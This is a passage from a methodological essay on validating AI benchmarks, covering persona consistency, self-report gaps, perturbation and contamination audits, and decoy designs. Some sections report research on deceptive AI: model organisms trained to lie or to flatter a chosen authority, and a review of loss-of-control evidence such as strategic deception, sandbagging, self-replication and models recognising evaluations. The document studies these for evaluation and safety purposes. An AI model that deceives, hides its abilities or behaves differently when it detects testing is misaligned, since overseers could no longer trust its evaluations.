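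General ability is a weaker defence of the capability labels. If every benchmark depends on it equally, removing it lowers the correlations for both same-label and different-label pairs, and the same-label correlations are still not clearly higher. Removing it could reveal a difference only if some benchmarks depend on general ability much more than others.

Concern that safety scores reflect general ability goes back at least to 2024, when Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*. According to Desai and colleagues, the paper found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. Its title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The newer study found a similar pattern for benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Ignoring sign, these correlated more strongly with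 capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but only by 0.04 on average.

Well-made safety benchmarks can still agree only weakly with one another. Whether a response is safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard a reader applies, so "safety detection" or "bias" may cover several attributes that have little to do with one another. Desai and colleagues say this themselves. Still, a developer who reports one bias benchmark has little basis for a general claim about bias, because another could rank the models quite differently.

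### A matrix that mostly passes

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a matrix designed in advance. The study examined language models that play a particular person. Each simulated persona rated itself on a personality questionnaire, chose between fixed options in 30 everyday scenes, and answered 18 open questions that a judge model scored. All three methods covered the same six traits, including respectfulness, assertiveness and creative imagination.

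The main dataset has 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Combining five ways of describing each persona with four models to play them gave 360 tests of Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria.

| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| The same trait correlates above zero across methods | 99% |
| It does so more strongly than different traits across methods | 79% |
| It does so more strongly than different traits within a method | 71% |
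| All three | 68% |

On two other datasets, with personas based on real users' conversations with chatbots, 75 and 63 percent of tests met all three criteria. These rates are high. With six traits, the second criterion requires each same-trait correlation to exceed ten others, which would happen only about one time in eleven if a general response style moved all the traits together.

Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets, but on the main dataset creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33 percent of its tests and the third in only 18 percent. Some overlap between creative imagination and intellectual curiosity is expected, because both belong to the same broader trait in the questionnaire's theory.

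One reason for the better results is that the researchers wrote all three tests for the same six traits, whereas Desai and colleagues had to group benchmarks that other people had written for different purposes. Another difference is that the test takers were 75 roles played by the same model, and the prompt described how each role differed from the others. In one version, the prompt stated the role's traits outright.

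A matrix of this kind can show that the three methods detect the same differences between roles, but not that a role resembles the person it is based on. One model produced all the answers and may have portrayed that person inaccurately in the same way in each test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such shared bias and treat their measure as a check of internal consistency.

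### What models say and what they do

Criterion evidence shows whether scores predict anything people care about, which agreement between tests leaves open. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this for questionnaires in which language models describe themselves. Earlier studies had found that such answers don't predict behaviour, but they used questionnaires written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

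The questionnaire did very well by internal standards. Its five factors all had an alpha of at least 0.93 and reappeared when Contreras split the data in half. For the criterion, each model answered 20 ordinary requests five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Three judge models rated all the responses on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
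|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

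A low correlation can also come from a noisy criterion, so Contreras corrected for this with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

The human ratings had reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but leaves those for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait and agreed well with the judge models. The rated models therefore differ in guardedness, but their descriptions of themselves don't reflect it.

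The results for single traits are uncertain because only 25 models were tested. The interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so the true correlation could be high enough to be useful. The 20 requests are also a small sample of what models do. The average correlation across traits is more certain, and it is low enough to reject the questionnaire as a general substitute for observing behaviour.

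The questionnaire also failed a simpler test of convergence. Contreras asked about the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). In the persona study, self-ratings and choices in scenes correlated at about 0.80 on the main dataset. The two studies used different traits and questions, but the contrast suggests that models can follow a description in their prompt much more consistently than they can describe their own habits.

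For responsiveness, self-report agreed much better with judge models than with people, so a researcher who had used only judge models as the criterion would have found a correlation of 0.53 and probably called the scale valid. The agreement remained after adjusting for the length and formatting of the responses. Contreras treats the finding as suggestive because it comes from one uncorrected test, and random variation around a single common factor could also explain it.

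### The criterion needs evidence too

The main difficulty with criterion evidence is that the criterion is also a measurement and can be wrong. For example, Contreras supplemented human ratings of models' guardedness with an objective measure, a count of words and phrases that usually signal a refusal. The count correlated 0.39 with models' self-reported guardedness, which seems to support the questionnaire. But it correlated −0.42 with the human ratings, meaning people tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, so Contreras discarded it. Someone who trusted the count because it was objective could have drawn the opposite conclusion about the questionnaire.

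A criterion can also agree with the scores because information has passed from one to the other. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which 124 people rated their own personalities and were also rated by staff and teammates. The staff saw the teammates' ratings before giving their own, and these two groups agreed best. Their ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.46 between the teammates' ratings and the participants' self-ratings.

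In one part of the persona study, Zhang and colleagues compared the personas' self-ratings with an online community's votes on the same characters' personalities. The correlation averaged 0.62, but it was 0.95 when the prompt contained the trait profile and about 0.30 when the model had to infer the personality from dialogue. The 0.95 mainly shows that the models can repeat what they were told, so the 0.30 is a better guide to how well they can infer a personality. The votes are also a rough criterion, since they cover five broad traits and give creative imagination and intellectual curiosity the same value.

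Another problem arises when evaluators compare only the best models. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of test takers lowers correlations. If u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group, the expected correlation is

r(narrow) = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

A benchmark that correlates 0.70 with success at work across all models would correlate only about 0.44 among leading models whose scores are half as spread out. A company choosing between those models should expect the benchmark to help less than the published correlation suggests. A low correlation among leading models is also weak evidence that the benchmark fails across the full range of models.

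How much evidence a criterion needs depends on the claim. Decisions by the maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified changes for METR are a good criterion for whether a project would accept a change, because those decisions are the outcome in question. METR only needed to adjust for how consistently the maintainers decide. Anyone using the same decisions as a criterion for "software engineering ability" would also need to validate them, since maintainers may reject sound code because it doesn't match the project's style.

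## Audit designs that keep the two kinds of check apart

An audit of a battery is also a measurement, and it can give a wrong verdict even when it runs without errors. Li and colleagues found this with their own *perturbation audit*, in which the auditor edits each item in a controlled way and checks whether the score changes only when it should. For example, relabelling the answer options shouldn't affect a score, but turning a toxic statement into a harmless one should change how a model classifies it.

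One audit covered five safety benchmarks and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave ten pairs of model and benchmark, called *cells*. The researchers took 200 items from each benchmark and applied format edits, paraphrases and *attribute edits*, which change the content that the construct depends on, to every item. They also logged each fault they found in their own software. After they repaired these faults, seven of the ten cells had a different verdict.

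### Five faults in one audit

Li and colleagues' *assurance* layer covers faults that an ordinary engineering review should catch, and their *faithfulness* layer covers faults that require reasoning about the construct to detect.

| Fault | Layer | What happened in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edits | Assurance | New answer labels never reached the prompt that the scorer used, so the "edited" items were identical to the originals |
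| Answer extraction | Assurance | The software could read only 44 percent of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, and counted the rest as wrong |
| Unfaithful scoring | Faithfulness | The software scored CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, the wrong way round |
| Broken pairing | Assurance | The uncertainty calculation resampled original and edited items separately, although they belong in pairs |
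| Mismatched metric | Faithfulness | The main statistic rewarded changed answers, but on the bias test BBQ a fair model's answers should stay the same |

CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the scorer should compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The audit's software treated it as a multiple-choice test and stored the stereotypical sentence as the right answer. Mistral-7B scored 0.99, which meant it had picked the stereotypical sentence 99 percent of the time. Someone who knew only that CrowS-Pairs is a fairness benchmark would have thought this an excellent result. The score was a valid number in the expected range, so it would have passed a form check.

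Swapping the demographic groups in BBQ's questions had no effect on Qwen-2.5-7B's results. On a benchmark where the answers should change with the edit, this would suggest a broken test. BBQ's answers should stay the same, so a perfectly fair model would also show no effect. The model may instead have been unable to do the task, since it scored 0.34 on questions with three options, barely better than guessing. Repairing the scorer can't establish whether the test is broken or the model is fair, because the meaning of the result depends on what the benchmark is for.

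The boundary between the layers isn't sharp. To score ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic statements, the software compared how likely the model was to begin its answer with the label for "toxic" or "non-toxic". But it had access to only the 50 most likely first tokens (words or parts of words), and usually neither label was among them. Both labels then got a log-probability of minus infinity, and the scorer defaulted to the more common one. Li and colleagues, who had introduced this fault while repairing another, class it as a faithfulness fault, but an engineer could have found it by noticing the infinities, without knowing what toxicity is.

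Their evidence for the pairing fault is the weakest. It comes from a model they later dropped, and they have no comparison of the same cell before and after the repair.

### A ratio and six gates

The audit summarises each cell with the *contrast selectivity ratio*:

CSR = |Δattr| / max(|Δfmt|, |Δsem|, 0.01)

Each Δ is the average absolute change in an item's score under attribute edits (attr), format edits (fmt) or paraphrases (sem). The 0.01 prevents division by zero. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, the three changes were 1.000, 0.120 and 0.105, so the ratio is 1.000/0.120, or 8.3. On BBQ they were 0.038, 0.113 and 0.088, so the ratio is 0.34. A ratio above 1 means that attribute edits affected the scores more than superficial edits did.

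The ratio can also be high because the denominator is tiny. Mistral-7B's ratio on XSTest, a test of excessive refusals, is 85 in large part because the format effect is only 0.012. Li and colleagues propose six gates to guard against this and the other faults.

| Gate | What a cell needs in order to pass | State of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Fewer than 20 percent of edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and any pattern-matching scorer can read at least 95 percent of answers | Partly working |
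| G2 | The original score beats guessing by at least two standard errors | Working |
| G3 | The larger of the format and paraphrase effects is at least 0.02 | Working |
| G4 | The uncertainty calculation keeps each original item together with its edits | Working |
| G5 | A label states whether the benchmark's answers should change under attribute edits | Proposed |
| G6 | Every repair to the scoring comes with an inspection of the scorer's output and a test that the old code fails | Proposed |

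The thresholds are engineering choices. With 200 items, two standard errors can reach 0.07, so the 0.02 in G3 is lenient. The researchers tried several other thresholds and got the same ten statuses.

### Why no cell could pass

Each cell receives the first status on this list that applies to it:

1. **Ineligible, because the edits don't reach the scorer:** both CrowS-Pairs cells.
2. **Failed G2, G3 or G4:** Qwen-2.5-7B on BBQ and Mistral-7B on XSTest.
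3. **Scorer not validated:** both ToxiGen cells, and Qwen-2.5-7B on XSTest.
4. **Ineligible, because the ratio doesn't suit the benchmark:** Mistral-7B on BBQ.
5. **Exploratory, because the cell passes the working gates but G5 or G6 is missing:** both TruthfulQA cells.
6. **Confirmatory, because the cell passes all six gates:** none.

Li and colleagues put numerical failures first because they are the most specific thing to report about a cell. This order affects the counts. For example, the ratio is unsuitable for BBQ with any model, but Qwen-2.5-7B is counted under failed gates because it also scored too close to guessing.

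The zero in the last line was certain before any model was run, however good the five benchmarks were, because G5 and G6 existed only as proposals and no cell could pass all six gates. The researchers say so and issue no verdict on any benchmark. They recommend withholding a verdict until the gates are in place and giving the reason for each cell, since an unvalidated scorer and a failed gate need different repairs.

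If G5 and G6 had been working, the two TruthfulQA cells could have become confirmatory. Even then, the ratio would have shown only that attribute edits had large effects, not that scores moved in the right direction. The researchers had planned to have people check the direction. When they dropped that part of the study, they followed their preregistered fallback and renamed the metric, which had been called the "construct sensitivity ratio".

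The missing check matters for TruthfulQA, where the attribute effect was exactly 1.000 for both models, meaning that every verdict reversed. The models had originally answered about half the questions correctly. After the edits, they got all of those questions wrong and the rest right. If the software had reversed the answer key, a model that ignored the edits and repeated its old answers would produce the same pattern. The ratio can't distinguish that from real sensitivity to the construct.

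### Placebo labels and private questions

An auditor can test an audit by giving it cases where the right result is already known. *Negative controls* contain nothing to find, and *positive controls* contain something the auditor put there. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses both in an audit for contamination. It compares a model's accuracy on a benchmark's published questions with its accuracy on two rewrites of each question that keep the same facts, numbers and answer. If the model does better on the published wording, it may have seen that wording in training.

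The simplest control is a *placebo label*. It uses three versions of an unpublished question and treats each in turn as the "public" one. A model's advantage is its score on the public version minus its average score on the other two. Suppose a model answers versions A and B correctly and C incorrectly. Its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when A is the public version, 0.5 again when B is, and 0 − 1 = −1 when C is. These add up to zero, as they must for any pattern of answers, so any other total would reveal a fault in the software. The total was zero for every model. This is close to a form check, because it tests the arithmetic and the handling of records but not whether a rewrite is as easy as the original.

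To estimate the gap that rewriting alone produces, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 mathematics and 40 science questions, kept them private and put them through the same rewriting process as the benchmark questions. Any gap between the original and rewritten versions of the private questions can't come from earlier exposure. They claim contamination only if the gap on the benchmark is clearly above zero and remains so after allowing for the private gap, its uncertainty and a further 2 points in case the two sets of questions aren't comparable.

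None of five open models met this rule on GSM8K or on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. To check how informative that result is, the researchers simulated audits with an artificial 10-point advantage for the public wording. The rule flagged only 5 percent of them on GSM8K and 11 percent on ARC. Without any advantage, it flagged at most 0.4 percent. A negative result on GSM8K therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95/0.996, or 0.95, and barely lowers the odds of a 10-point advantage, whereas a positive result would have been much more informative.

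### Planting a leak

Opoku and Banahene also deliberately contaminated four small models by training them on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions, using four random seeds for each model. They left out another 100 questions for comparison. The table gives the gains in percentage points relative to the questions left out.

| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on rewrites the model never saw | Gap that the audit can see |
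|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76 percent of the benefit carried over to the rewrites, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to 113 percent. Comparing originals with rewrites can't detect that part. For StableLM, the gap between originals and rewrites even had the wrong sign. The audit measures only the advantage from familiar wording, which is only part of contamination, so the audit itself underrepresents its construct. The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the share could be different for a large model trained on the questions once among billions of other documents.

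A positive control can fail too. In a first attempt on ARC, the leaked records ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A", but the scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option and never shows it the letters. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, while accuracy on the others rose by 4. The training loss had dropped normally, so the training log showed no sign of a fault. The researchers caught the failure because they had required in advance that the leak raise accuracy by at least 5 points relative to the other questions before they interpreted any other result.

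They then leaked the text of the right option instead. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 49 points relative to the comparison questions, but the audit showed a gap of −2. The rewrites had kept the answer options word for word, so a memorised answer worked equally well on both versions. This second attempt broke the study's rule against further experiments on ARC. The researchers disclose this and suggest that readers who object discount the result.

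### Models with a known trait

A contaminated model is an example of what AI researchers call a *model organism*, a model in which the researcher has set the level of some attribute. Researchers can use model organisms to test any battery that has a clear construct. If they train one copy of a model to have a trait and leave another without it, a battery that measures the trait should give the two copies different scores.

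*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this to a method for identifying whose approval a model's behaviour is aimed at. Because nobody knows the right answer for a new model, the researchers train several models, each to be sycophantic towards one particular authority, and check that the method finds the largest effect for that authority. If the largest effect were always for the grader, regardless of training, the method would probably be flawed.

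For the honesty battery, an evaluator would want at least two such models. The first lies to customers under pressure but has the same knowledge as the original model, so its score should fall. The second has lost some medical knowledge but is as honest as before, so its score should stay the same. Questions about whether lying is wrong would fail to detect the first model's dishonesty, because it can still give the right answers. Sales scenes that depend on obscure medical facts would wrongly lower the second model's score. Testing with these models comes close to providing the evidence that the causal account of measurement requires, because the researcher changes the attribute and checks whether the scores change too.

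Prompts are an easier way to create known differences. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 five system prompts, each holding it to a known kind of behaviour, and checks whether a scoring rubric ranks the five versions as expected. The paper runs this check because judge models with the same bias can agree on a meaningless score. Five versions can be ranked in 120 orders, so a rubric is unlikely to produce the expected one by chance.

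Prompting models to adopt traits can also make a test too easy to validate. *MindShift* (2025) inserted personality descriptions into prompts and gave the models the MMPI, a long-established clinical questionnaire. The scores of large instruction-tuned models shifted in the expected direction in 95 to 100 percent of cases, and the paper concludes that the MMPI is a valid test of personality traits in language models. This result shows that models can answer a questionnaire in character, but not that an unprompted model's answers describe its behaviour, which they mostly didn't in Contreras's study of 25 models.

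### Two bars for admitting an item

An auditor can also keep the two kinds of check apart for single items. *FactoryBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 69,691 questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, such as which fault a recording shows. For 102 of them, an expert worked out and documented a full solution. An item could enter this set only by clearing two independent bars:

- **Provenance:** Apart from its digits, the question had to match the output of the official question generator byte for byte. This excluded anything written by hand, however good it looked.
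- **No known unfixed shortcut:** The item had never had a construct-validity defect, or someone had fixed the defect and an independent solver had then worked through the item without seeing the stored answer.

A program can check provenance without any information about robots, while looking for shortcuts requires an idea of what the question should test. An item can easily pass one check and fail the other, so a combined score would hide which check it failed.

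The bar on shortcuts excludes only known defects, so its strength depends on how thorough the search for them was. Solving an item blind mainly tests its answer key, since the solver might have used the same shortcut as a model. Independent solvers had tried only 20 of the items and reproduced the stored answer for 19. With so few attempts, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 75 percent.

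To test whether models use the recordings at all, the researchers ran a partial-input control on an earlier set of 400 questions. They replaced the sensor readings with random drift and left the wording and options unchanged. All four models lost between 8 and 18 points on questions about what would have happened under different conditions, but their scores barely changed on the simplest questions, which asked about the robot's current state.

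*FactoryBench* takes the second result as a sign that many of the simple questions can be answered from their wording alone. But if the wording gave the answers away, the four models should have scored well above chance both with the real recordings and in the control. After correction for guessing, they scored between −16 and 3 percent with the real recordings, so they had almost no above-chance performance for the control to remove. The control would be more informative with a test taker who can do the task, such as the robotics expert who later scored 96 percent on a sample of such questions using analysis software.

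### Rating one kind of validity at a time

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, separate their verdicts differently, by rating three kinds of validity. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Some studies cover several properties, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to rate. Three reviewers rated each pair for *construct validity* (whether the study measures the property), *content validity* (whether it covers all the important aspects) and *external validity* (whether the results carry over to real use). The table shows the number of pairs that received each final rating.

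| Type of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Separate ratings show what a study needs next. A study of whether models know when they are being evaluated failed on construct validity because a model might recognise a public benchmark from memory, so it needs a different test. A study of models that hide their abilities failed on external validity and needs more realistic conditions. However, Uuk and colleagues combine the three ratings into one label, and a single "insufficient" makes the evidence "speculative". Both studies get that label, so a reader who sees only the label can't tell which problem each one has.

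The review doesn't rate software faults separately. If nobody noticed that a scorer was scoring in reverse, as on CrowS-Pairs, the study could still receive three ratings of "reasonable". A review like this therefore needs something like the six gates alongside it.

A study can also keep a good rating after its finding has gone out of date. The best-rated study in the review, from 2025, found that models lacked situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Claude Opus 4.6 has since recognised most of the evaluations in AISI's tests.

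### An illustrative design with decoy batteries

The following design combines these ideas to test how well an audit separates batteries that measure honesty from batteries that only appear to. It is an illustration, not an established protocol.

1. A preparation team collects ten honesty batteries whose interpretation already has independent support, for example from known-trait models.
2. The team makes a *decoy* of each one. The decoy has the same file syntax, field names, identifiers, category labels, number of items and description, but its items measure something else.
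3. Someone outside the team checks the keys and scorers of all 20 batteries and keeps a separate record of item soundness. Otherwise a careless wrong key could give a decoy away.
4. The team assigns random codes to the batteries and shuffles them.
5. A form reviewer runs the form checks and records a pass or a fail for each battery. This reviewer doesn't need to know what the batteries are for.
6. Construct reviewers receive a written definition of honesty, the items and a set of models' responses. They don't see the form results or know how many decoys there are. For each battery they record whether the evidence supports the interpretation, and why.
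7. The team reveals the codes and counts the passes separately for each audit.

Suppose the results are these:

| Audit | Real batteries that pass | Decoys that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Construct | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4.5 | 82% |

All 20 batteries pass the form audit, so a pass doesn't change the odds that a battery measures honesty. A pass in the construct audit multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises a 50 percent probability to 82 percent. A fail changes the odds more, multiplying them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, which lowers a 50 percent probability to 11 percent.

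With only ten batteries of each kind, these figures are rough. An approximate 95 percent interval for the ratio of 4.5 runs from 1.3 to 16, so the 82 percent could be anywhere from 56 to 94. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one in five batteries offered as honesty tests really measures honesty, a pass raises the probability from 20 to 53 percent.

The calculation also relies on step 1. If some of the "real" batteries don't measure honesty, the 4.5 describes how well reviewers distinguish originals from copies, which is a different skill.

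When the reviewers go on to audit a new battery, they report two verdicts and don't average them:

| | Evidence supports the construct | Evidence doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Form passes** | Use the scores for the stated purpose | Don't use them for that purpose, however tidy the files are |
| **Form fails** | Repair the files or rerun the battery before relying on the scores | Redesign the battery before spending time on repairs |

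Each team also needs a log of its own mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend recording how the team found each fault, which results it affected, how it looked in the reported numbers, whether an earlier repair introduced it, and how much the fix changed the results. Without the last two items, a reader can't tell whether a change repaired a fault or introduced one.

### Cost and decoys that are too easy

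Reviewers' time costs much more than computing. The perturbation audit by Li and colleagues took about 26 hours on one consumer graphics card. The time needed for review depends on the subject. If each construct reviewer reads 20 items from each of the 20 batteries, or 400 items in total, honesty scenes would take about seven hours at a minute per item. The robotics expert who answered *FactoryBench* questions needed two working days for 60 items, including time to build the tools. At that pace, 400 items would take more than 13 working days.

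Reading a sample also has a drawback, because it can miss replaced items entirely. If someone has replaced 20 of a battery's 200 items, a random sample of 20 will contain none of the replacements about 11 percent of the time.

The decoy exercise tests the reviewers and their method, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat it for every new battery, but would for a new construct or a new team. Testing the same reviewers again would require new decoys once they have seen the answers to the old ones.

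The difficulty of the decoys largely determines the result. Anyone would notice questions about capital cities in an honesty battery, so a set of such decoys would make almost any audit look good. The preparation team should therefore include several levels of difficulty and report them separately. The ten decoys in the example might break down like this:

| Content of the decoy | Decoys that pass |
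|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0 of 4 |
| Questions about whether lying is wrong | 0 of 3 |
| Sales scenes based on facts that many models don't know | 2 of 3 |

The overall ratio is still 4.5. But for the hardest decoys it is 0.9 divided by 2/3, or 1.35, so a pass raises a 50 percent probability only to 57 percent. Real batteries that go wrong are more likely to resemble the sales scenes than the capital cities, because they were built to measure honesty. The lower ratio is therefore the better guide, although three decoys are far too few to rely on.

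### Disagreement and artificial models

Construct reviewers may disagree. In the loss-of-control review, all three reviewers gave the same rating in 60 percent of cases. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.24.

Uuk and colleagues point out that 79 percent of the ratings were "proceed with caution", which makes chance agreement high and kappa low. Agreement was 0.67 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for lopsided ratings. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but a scale on which most studies get the middle rating does little to separate better studies from worse ones. The reviewers may also have agreed partly because they had access to the same AI-generated assessments.

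In the decoy design, the remedy depends on what the reviewers disagree about. If one thinks honesty includes volunteering one's own mistakes and another doesn't, they need to audit the battery once under each definition, and it may pass one audit and fail the other. If they share a definition but disagree about whether the items fit it, the report should give the split vote. Decoys also test the reviewers, and one who approves eight of the ten decoys should have little say about the next battery.

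The known-trait models raise a different doubt, because a model trained to lie may not resemble one that people use. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should reliably show the intended behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. Researchers seldom check both. Six of the earlier studies it compares report how often the model shows the target behaviour, but none of the six fully reports whether the model kept its general chat ability.

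Training can do a lot of unintended damage. In one of Opoku and Banahene's contamination experiments, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on questions the researchers hadn't leaked. If something similar happened to a model trained to lie, its score on an honesty battery might fall because it no longer understood the questions. The evaluator can check for this by giving the model the same questions without any pressure to lie, and by training a comparison model for just as long on harmless material.

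Even a well-made model organism gives stronger evidence that a battery is bad than that it is good. Suppose a model is trained to lie and an independent check shows that the training worked. If the battery gives that model the same score as the honest model it was trained from, the battery has failed an easy test. If the scores differ, the battery may still miss a deployed model that lies rarely, and only in situations the battery's developers didn't think to include.
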